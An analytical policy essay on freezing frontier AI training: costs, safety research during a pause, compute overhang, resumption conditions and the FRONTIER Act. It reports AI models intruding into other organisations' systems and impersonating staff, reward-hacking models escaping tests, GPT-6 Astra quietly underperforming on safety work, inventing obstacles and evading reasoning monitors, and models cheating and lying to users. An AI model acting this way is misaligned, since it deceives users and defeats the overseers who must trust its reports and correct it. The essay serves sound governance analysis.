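Suppose governments had enforced the pause at GPT-4's level that the March 2023 open letter asked for, and had never lifted it. The losses would have depended on whether they limited ability or compute. DeepSeek-R1 is much better than GPT-4 but took only about a fifth as much compute to train, so a compute cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed it.

| Development since March 2023 | Permanent ban on models more able than GPT-4 | Permanent cap at GPT-4's training compute |
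|---|---|---|
| AI-supported breast screening, AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Scientists' time savings | Smaller | Somewhat smaller |
| DeepSeek-R1 and similar reasoning models | Lost | Allowed, perhaps later |
| AI proofs of long-open problems | Lost | Probably lost |
| The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face | Avoided | Probably avoided |
| Scams and propaganda written with GPT-4 | Not avoided | Not avoided |

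The entries are judgements, since nobody knows what developers would have achieved with smaller models if they couldn't have trained bigger ones. DeepSeek might have developed R1 sooner, because every talented engineer would have been working on efficiency. It might also have taken longer, because its researchers couldn't have learned from larger models elsewhere.

The intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face is the kind of harm the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to prevent. A permanent pause would also have avoided the similar cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. A smaller incident followed in October 2026, when AI agents in another firm's safety test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI said the agents reached no private data.

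The newer models have probably done more good than harm so far, which makes a permanent pause look like a mistake. These incidents were alarming but did limited damage. Millions of people use the models every day, and mathematicians have answers they might otherwise have waited decades for, though the gains are less impressive in the economic statistics.

The 2023 case is good evidence of what a freeze loses but poor evidence about the danger it is meant to prevent, because the losses accumulate every year while a catastrophe would happen only once. If continued development had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2026, nearly four years would still have passed without one in 95 out of 100 cases. Supporters of a pause could add that developers used those years to build systems that speed up AI research, which brings the main danger closer.

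### Investment and growth

Companies are investing as if better models were certain to come. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects spending of $10.3 trillion on data centres, power systems and chips between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Under a ban, much of that money would go to other things, so the loss would be the difference between what AI would have returned and what the next best investment returns.

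That difference could be small or even negative. In a November 2026 discussion, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and estimated that it would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the planned spending (reported in IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). If he is right, investors will lose a lot of money with or without a ban.

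A sudden halt would still hurt the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the data centre boom has raised output. Building the data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brings the total to 0.6%, or very roughly $200 billion a year. The boom has also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The model is nearly symmetric, so if the building and share-price booms both ended, the economy would lose about as much as it gained.

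A ban on large training runs would probably do limited harm to data-centre construction, because companies would still need the centres to run existing models. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* quotes an estimate from the research firm Capital Economics that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off growth. The effect on share prices could be worse, because investors have paid for profits they expect from models that a ban would forbid.

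Much of the industrial loss would fall outside the United States. IBTimes UK reports that Furman estimated about 75% of data centre investment is spent on imports, and that Paul Krugman concluded Taiwan and South Korea would feel most of a decline. Governments would also need those countries' help to track chips, so a treaty might have to compensate them.

All of these are effects on demand, which central banks can partly offset by cutting interest rates. The lasting loss would be slower productivity growth. To take an invented figure, if better general-purpose models would have added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, a five-year freeze would leave output about 2.5% lower than it could have been. That is about four times the whole effect of the boom in Furman's estimate. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not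 large".

Higher income may also be worth less than it seems if pursuing it means risking death. In 2024, the economist Chad Jones published a model of a society that chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best choice depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and that AI would make everyone ten times richer at the cost of a single chance of extinction. The highest acceptable chance is

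1 − (value of a year of life now ÷ value of a year of life when richer)

If each doubling of income is worth the same amount (logarithmic utility), a year of life at ten times today's income is worth 6 + ln 10, or 8.3 units, and the highest acceptable risk is about 28%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that a year at c times today's income is worth 7 − 1/c, the same tenfold increase raises the value of a year only to 6.9, and the limit is 13%. Under that second assumption, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above about 14%, because people who already live comfortably gain little from becoming richer.

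In Jones's model, society accepts a much greater risk if AI also reduces deaths, because extra years of healthy life do not lose value the way extra cars do. The economic case against a long freeze therefore depends more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom takes the medical argument as far as it will go. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years. Building it at once is then better for them than never building it if

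(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends very much on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same sum would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% figure is less persuasive than the arithmetic makes it seem. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something people care about.

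Bostrom also recognises that a choice between now and never is unrealistic, so he uses fuller models to estimate how long to wait while research makes the system safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. The longest useful delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting helps little if it hardly progresses, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast. He would often prefer to move quickly now and pause for months or a few years once the most powerful systems exist, when he expects safety researchers to learn fastest.

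Bostrom's result depends on his assumption that people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, which means that 2.5% die each year. The actual rate is only 0.73%, or about 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, because so many people are young. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then less than a year with Bostrom's death rate but about eleven years with the actual rate, or somewhat less if we account for people aging during the delay. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about people now living could want a fairly long freeze.

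People would also disagree because their circumstances differ. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he replied, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65 and calls the argument for going faster "abhorrent". Bostrom says his models are not a policy recommendation, because a real pause could go wrong in ways the models leave out.

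The largest omission is people not yet born. In an earlier paper, Bostrom (2003) calculated that if all possible future people count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom therefore reached almost opposite conclusions by starting from different views about who matters. Carlsmith considers ignoring future people a glaring moral omission, but he notes that waiting endangers them too, since a war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation during the delay. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year and expects that a delay of a few years, and possibly many more, would be worth it.

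### A break-even calculation

A much simpler calculation illustrates what people would have to believe to support a ban. Suppose that more capable general-purpose models would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, beyond what existing and narrow models could do. Delaying them by a year would then lead to about 6 million more deaths. These deaths could happen after the ban ends, because if a treatment arrives a year late, people die in the year when doctors would otherwise have had it.

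Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

(10% × 60 million) ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

The reduction has to last. A ban that only postponed the same gamble by a year would not count.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed for one year's delay (percentage points) |
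|---|---|
| Better models would prevent 10% of deaths | 0.07 |
| They would prevent 1% | 0.007 |
| They would prevent all deaths | 0.73 |
| Each person saved would have lived 15 more years, against 40 for the average person | 0.03 |
| The ban has only an even chance of holding | 0.15 if it holds |
| The ban raises the risk of extinction from war or other causes by 0.05 points | 0.12 |
| Each person alive stands for 99 future people as well | 0.0007 |

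Nobody has good evidence about what share of deaths better models would prevent, and the size of that share matters a great deal. Ten per cent may be far too high for the next few generations of models, and far too low for a superintelligence that could stop ageing. The weight given to future people matters as much. Someone who gives them even modest weight will accept a year's delay for a tiny reduction in risk, as long as the delay does not create other dangers.

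A longer ban has to reduce the risk more to be justified. On the first line's assumptions, a ten-year ban would have to lower it by 0.73 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks ten years of safety work would halve it expects a reduction of 5 points, about seven times what is needed. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, a ban longer than about 16 months could not be justified even if it eliminated the risk.

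Experts disagree about how dangerous more capable AI would be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Researchers above and below that threshold could agree on how many medicines and how much money would be lost to a freeze and still disagree about whether to have one.

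The benefit of a temporary ban depends on how much it reduces the risk, not just on how large the risk is. On this arithmetic, someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks another year would change nothing has no reason to support a one-year ban. Someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a year would cut it by a tenth should support one, because that is nearly three times the reduction needed to justify the ban.

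## Would a freeze help safety research, and how could it end?

A temporary ban reduces the risk only if people use the time to make later models safer. Much of this work is alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. But a cap that applies regardless of purpose also stops large training runs meant to improve alignment, so a freeze could hold back research governments would need before ending it.

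### Learning from existing models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 to proposals for a pause at GPT-4's level. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. Belrose argued that a pause would break this cycle, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no more capable than GPT-4, which already behaved fairly well. Before 2020 these researchers had no capable language models to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, very little of which proved useful in Belrose's judgement.

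Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think alignment is going much worse than that. Nobody can set a model's goals by adjusting its parameters by hand. Users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and the models cheat on tasks and lie to users even though developers try hard to prevent this. Controlling a superintelligence would be far harder, so Scher and colleagues want a halt until researchers solve the critical problems.

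They also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so researchers could not study those problems first in weaker models. Belrose answered that progress would normally be gradual. Each model would be only a little more capable than the last, so new problems would appear while they were still fairly harmless, and well-tested older models could help fix them. This argument is less convincing now that companies are using AI to speed up AI research.

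The models have also changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

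Amodei is not defending a cap, but if he is right about current models, Belrose's objection is much weaker than it was, because researchers could learn a lot during a freeze without new models to study. The intrusions of July 2026 support his view of current models, since they gave researchers real misbehaviour to examine, whereas in 2023 they had mostly hypothetical cases.

It is less clear how long researchers could keep learning from the models of 2026. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years even if AI speeds it up. If it takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, researchers could run out of things to learn from those models well before it is finished.

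### Safety work that needs a large new run

Much safety research involves little or no training. Researchers can examine the inside of a finished model, test it for dangerous behaviour, or build tools to monitor what it does. Other projects train an existing model a little further, usually with far less compute than its original training took.

In one such project, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make models more honest. They trained two of OpenAI's models to think through a written set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because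 they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic traced one cause of dangerous behaviour by training an existing model further, without pre-training a new one. It used reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for each success. If a task is badly designed, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real sets of tasks with this flaw. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy the program that graded it, gave advice on making bioweapons. The model had behaved much better before this training.

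A cap would do more harm to research on pre-training. Researchers can try an idea on small models, but they need a large run to find out whether it works in a large one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the improved behaviour of GPT-6 Astra partly to changes in pre-training and partly to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, so a freeze that began just before Astra's training run would have left people using Sol.

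But Astra also had new faults. Unlike Sol, it did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when researchers instructed them to try. A freeze would have stopped OpenAI from creating these faults, so researchers would not have discovered them.

### Repairing a model under a cap

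Developers often learn about a fault only after millions of people have started using the model. How easily they could fix it during a freeze depends on how the law treats post-training.

The draft treaty allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from lying about whether it has finished its work. The model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and the developer has it attempt 50,000 tasks ten times each, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 10 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and learning from it about six, so the total is

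8 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is well within the limit, although the American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it because it exceeds 10^22. Most repairs of a single fault would probably be within the limit too.

Redoing a large part of a model's post-training would exceed the treaty's compute limit. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. Even a modest cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^24 operations in three days, ten times what the treaty allows.

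The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is much stricter about repairs, because nobody could modify or fine-tune an advanced system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did poor work on safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI calculated how one dataset had changed the model's parameters and subtracted those changes from the finished model, after which the difference between Astra's safety work and its other work disappeared. The draft treaty might not count this subtraction as training, since it takes about one operation per parameter and involves no learning, but the bill would forbid it.

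OpenAI does not normally use this method and still does not know exactly what caused the fault. Developers could also respond to a fault by adding monitors or withdrawing the model. Even so, it is hard to defend a safety law that stops a company from repairing a model people already use.

Legislators could exempt training that makes a model safer, but officials would then have to judge the purpose of the training. Belrose pointed out that most alignment methods, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, also make the model more useful. Allowing a small amount of further training for any purpose, as the treaty does, avoids that judgement and still permits most repairs to existing models.

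### Letting AI do the safety research

AI companies hope their models will do much of the safety research. A freeze on training would not prevent this, since existing models would stay in use. It would keep the models doing this research at a level of ability people had had time to test, which might suit those who worry about trusting them.

Astra's fault is the best evidence so far on how far to trust them. OpenAI's staff noticed that on safety projects the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. IT之家 describes one researcher whose project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names and comments, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded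 items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, because safety researchers often ask for things that look dangerous, such as a model trained to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The problem was rare in everyday use by OpenAI's staff. IT之家 reports that Astra explicitly decided to hold back help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of comparable requests about capabilities.

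Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, replied that such a surprise means developers have no idea what is going on inside the model and should back off. That goes too far, because staff noticed the fault and the previous model did not have it. But OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions, and people became suspicious because the work was visibly going badly. They would get no such warning if a model produced a convincing but mistaken proof that its successor was safe.

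Relying on AI to solve alignment is a gamble because nobody has a reliable way to check that a superintelligence will behave well. If researchers could check the results, they could use a model they did not trust, as mathematicians can use any program that produces a proof they can verify. A model able to do alignment research without much help could probably also do the research that makes AI more capable, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

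### The delays of 2026

No government has tried a freeze, but two companies briefly held back some of their training in 2026.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of the training for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early tests suggested that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. Engineers used the time to isolate research computers from the internet, attack their own systems to look for weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of the company's training. The monitors are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and use roughly a fifth as much compute as the work they watch. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement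 learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer, after its models got into real computer systems during tests. It had learned more from an earlier stop in April, when it banned changes to its practice tasks for about a month because staff were creating tasks faster than anyone could check them. That month, reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks' environments for problems such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. The company allowed those environments back only after repairs.

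In November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and worked on cleaner training data. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

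The delays show that companies can find useful safety work within weeks, and that they had neglected some of it while training at full speed. But most of this work was security and quality control, which takes less time than learning how to align a superintelligence. Both companies also knew they would soon train again. Anthropic has a reason to clean its training data because it will use the data in January. It would have much less reason to do so during a ban that might last decades.

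A few weeks were not always enough either. IT之家 reports that OpenAI first noticed Astra's poor work on safety research on 20 August. Twelve days later, the company announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. That judgement was about the risk of severe harm, which this fault may not have posed, but OpenAI had still not published its investigation when people began using the model.

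During its pause, OpenAI prioritized projects by purpose, moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first while many other projects waited for the new security measures. A company can do this fairly easily, because its managers know what their own teams are working on and gain nothing from deceiving themselves. A government official who gave safety projects priority would have to rely on what companies said about their work.

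In an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the delays a good first step but wanted slowdowns that are predictable and that outsiders can verify. Each company chose when to stop and when it had done enough. The companies also face strong pressure to resume, since customers can leave for a rival with a better model.

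### The jump when a cap comes off

A longer freeze creates a problem that a six-week delay does not, because companies would keep buying chips to run existing models and researchers might keep improving training methods. When the ban ended, developers could use the accumulated chips, called a compute overhang, and any better training methods all at once.

Suppose a freeze lasts three years, the number of chips available for training doubles every year, and training efficiency triples every year. The first large run afterwards could have the effect of one

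2^3 × 3^3 = 216

times as large as the biggest run before the freeze. Without a freeze, training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency growing threefold would produce the same increase in about two years. So AI would be less advanced than if there had been no freeze, but developers would have skipped the models in between. Belrose considered sudden jumps the main source of danger from misaligned AI, because researchers would have no chance to find problems in models of intermediate ability.

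The size of the jump depends on the level of the cap and on what else the ban limits. The table uses the same assumptions, with the largest run before the freeze at 10^27 FLOP. In the last row, limits on research slow efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year.

| What the ban limits | Jump after a cap of 10^24 | Jump after a cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 216-fold | 8-fold |
| Training runs and the supply of training chips | 27-fold | None |
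| Training runs, training chips and research | 3.4-fold | None |

The jumps are smaller under the higher cap because developers could use each new method as soon as someone discovered it. Under the lower cap, better methods would accumulate for three years without producing a model as good as the existing ones.

Limiting chips as well as training therefore removes much of the problem. The "hardwired pause" goes furthest, but factories would still make chips for inference. Cheaper inference would make existing models more capable during the freeze, because they could run for longer on each problem or in more copies. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, which comes to a 16-fold gain in a decade.

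Governments could also raise the cap in stages. Three sixfold increases a year apart would cover the 216-fold jump, with time to study the models trained at each stage. That would be slower than the 15-fold yearly growth in the example without a freeze. Belrose doubted that governments would be so careful and expected a fight over when and how to lift a pause, with little regard for the state of safety research. Progress in countries outside the agreement would also limit how long members could wait.

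### Deciding that it is safe to resume

Supporters of a ban have proposed several conditions for ending it.

| Proposal | When development could resume | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
| Draft treaty | When researchers have solved the critical alignment problems | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
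| Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | When the new federal department has its staff and has issued safety rules | The department |

Scientific agreement would be hard to recognise. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Amodei, who has put it at 10% to 25%. Both take the danger seriously, but Bengio signed the 2025 statement and Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models. Someone would have to choose which scientists count and how many dissenters to allow. Public support is easier to measure, but it might depend more on unemployment or a recent accident than on alignment.

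The treaty's condition is more relevant to the danger. Since Scher and colleagues regard cheating and lying by today's models as signs that developers are not ready, they would presumably want developers to have a record of solving such problems before trying harder ones. But a good record on weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, and even a weak model's record is hard to establish by testing. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests must be indistinguishable to the model from real use.

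The bill's condition is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a department has staff and has published rules. But meeting it would also provide the least evidence of safety, because the department could end the pause with weak rules. Congress could also prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to pay for the staff. Officials would decide which models to approve only after the pause ended, using the department's rules.

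Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggests a similar test for voluntary delays. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay combines the two approaches, since it has a date but could be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

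All of these conditions require somebody to decide what is safe enough, either directly or through the rules. Supporters wanted a purpose-blind cap because nobody could reliably make that decision about a model before training it. As long as that remains true, no official can honestly lift the ban. If researchers learn to predict how a model will behave, officials could judge projects individually and would no longer need a purpose-blind cap.

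A temporary cap would only postpone this judgement, but it could still be useful. Officials would have more evidence when they decided, and could decide about a whole class of models at once. If they raised the limit in small steps, they would only have to judge models slightly larger than ones researchers had already studied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A ban would make developers wait until there is enough evidence of safety, whereas Anthropic continues until there is enough evidence of danger. When the evidence is unclear, as it is now, a ban would keep developers waiting, while Anthropic's approach lets it continue.

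### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting restrictions. Biologists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them after agreeing on precautions. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on testing led to a permanent treaty against tests above ground, and bans on human cloning have shown little sign of ending. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the accident at Fukushima, was supposed to last three months, but the government then made it part of a plan to close every reactor. Regulation can also have the effect of a ban without anyone declaring one. Matthew Barnett pointed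 out that building a nuclear plant in the United States remained legal, yet capacity had barely grown since 1990 because regulators could keep tightening the requirements.

He expected an AI pause to follow the German pattern unless something prevented it. A developer cannot prove that a model is safe if the model might be hiding its intentions, so a law that demanded proof could remain in force for decades. People who want to protect their jobs, or who dislike AI, would join those who fear extinction in defending the law. Because of the overhang, a longer pause would be followed by a larger jump, which would give governments more reason to extend the pause again.

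The pressure to resume large training runs would also be much stronger than the pressure to resume cloning was. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November, according to Scripps News, and better models could bring large benefits outside safety research. A fixed cap would limit AI capabilities less as training became more efficient, so governments that wanted a permanent freeze would have to keep lowering the cap or stop research into training efficiency.

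These are also ways to keep the eventual jump small. A ban that limits chips and research is safer to lift, but governments can keep it going for longer, and it needs more surveillance. Matthew Barnett expected that as training became cheaper, a lasting ban would eventually need something like a global police state, and that the damage to political life could outlast the ban. He accepted that even this would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the arguments for expecting one were too abstract and had too little evidence from real systems. That objection is weaker after the intrusions of July 2026, although none of them came close to a catastrophe.

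Drafters could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by having it expire unless governments renewed it. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could keep the limits in force by vetoing any increase. If renewal required the consent of both, either could end the limits by refusing, and a company or government that wanted to race would only have to wait for the expiry date. Anyone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal will find that hard to accept, even if the alternative is a ban that might never end.

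## Would rules that judge each model or project work better?

Someone has to decide what is safe enough before a freeze can end. Most alternatives to a purpose-blind cap would require people to start making that decision now, about particular models, companies or branches of technology. How well such a rule works depends on who judges, when they judge, what evidence they use, and how easily anyone can undo a mistake.

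### Compute as a filter

Under the European Union's AI Act, a compute threshold only starts an inquiry. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the Act's duties on testing and security apply.

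The company behind Inflection-2 could have argued that its model was too far behind the leaders to be dangerous, which would not have helped it under a cap. The Commission can also designate models that the threshold wrongly misses, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as test results, training data and the number of users, so DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be a natural candidate.

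If the Commission treats a harmless model as risky, the provider pays for some unnecessary tests. If it misses a dangerous one, it can later order the provider to withdraw the model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so a company could avoid most of them by keeping a model in its own laboratory. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

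In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models. They point out that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, so a rule based on training compute may soon be out of date. American regulators already supervise whole companies in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Regulating AI companies this way would cover their unreleased models, but it could miss a small company that trains a capable model cheaply.

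### Verifiers who weigh benefits against risks

A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous. AI companies began setting such thresholds for themselves as "if-then commitments", which require a company to have certain protections if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, Karnofsky (2024) admitted that many of these commitments were vague and had little justification. He defended them as first versions that companies could improve with experience, because mature research on AI risks could take decades. That is a good reason for a company to try a rough threshold, but a weaker reason to put one into a law that takes years to amend.

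The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, mostly leaves the details to specialists. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It divides developers into three groups. Each group has its own duties as well as those of the group above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
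| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

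The last group contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would not need permission.

The private verifiers would decide whether a company had reduced its catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The bill defines the level as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. Supporters of a cap that applies regardless of a model's purpose say nobody can make this judgement reliably.

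A verifier's decision could depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. A verifier who thought a model had a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction would count about 8 million expected deaths, which few benefits could outweigh. One who put the chance at one in a billion would count about eight, and would pass almost any useful model. Verifiers would have more evidence about smaller dangers such as cyberattacks, which the bill also covers if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

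A verifier would have reasons to be too strict and reasons to be too lenient. It could lose its licence if it approved models whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. But developers hire the verifiers, and with only about five potential clients, a verifier that offended one could lose much of its business. The government must write rules against conflicts of interest, but the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

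Supporters of the bill think private verifiers would adapt faster than the law could. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which discusses an earlier draft, argues against simply paying a government agency to run the tests on the grounds that the tests don't exist yet. A licence cannot make up for the missing tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five leading laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

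The institute was discussing a different framework, in which a federal agency would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. Such a rule would be only as strict as the agency's staffing allowed, and a company could benefit from lobbying to keep the agency small.

### How the government could intervene

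The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop a model. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. In an emergency, the Secretary can act before hearing the developer's side.

This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that the evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for ten years. Unless it says otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by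 distilling the model.

The burden of proof is on the Secretary, so development continues while the evidence is unclear. Missing a danger could do far more harm than an unjustified order, which might delay a company by a few months. The word "imminent" makes missing one more likely, because a laboratory might have good reason to worry about a training run months before anyone could show that a catastrophe was close.

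Another flaw in the compute threshold is that the government can raise it to exempt models that have become harmless but cannot lower it to cover small models that have become dangerous. If training efficiency triples every year, after three years a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. No part of the bill would apply to a company with billions of dollars in revenue if it never trained a model above the threshold.

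The sponsors are still changing the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version Trahan summarized in November would let stricter state laws stand, unlike the original bill. The current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

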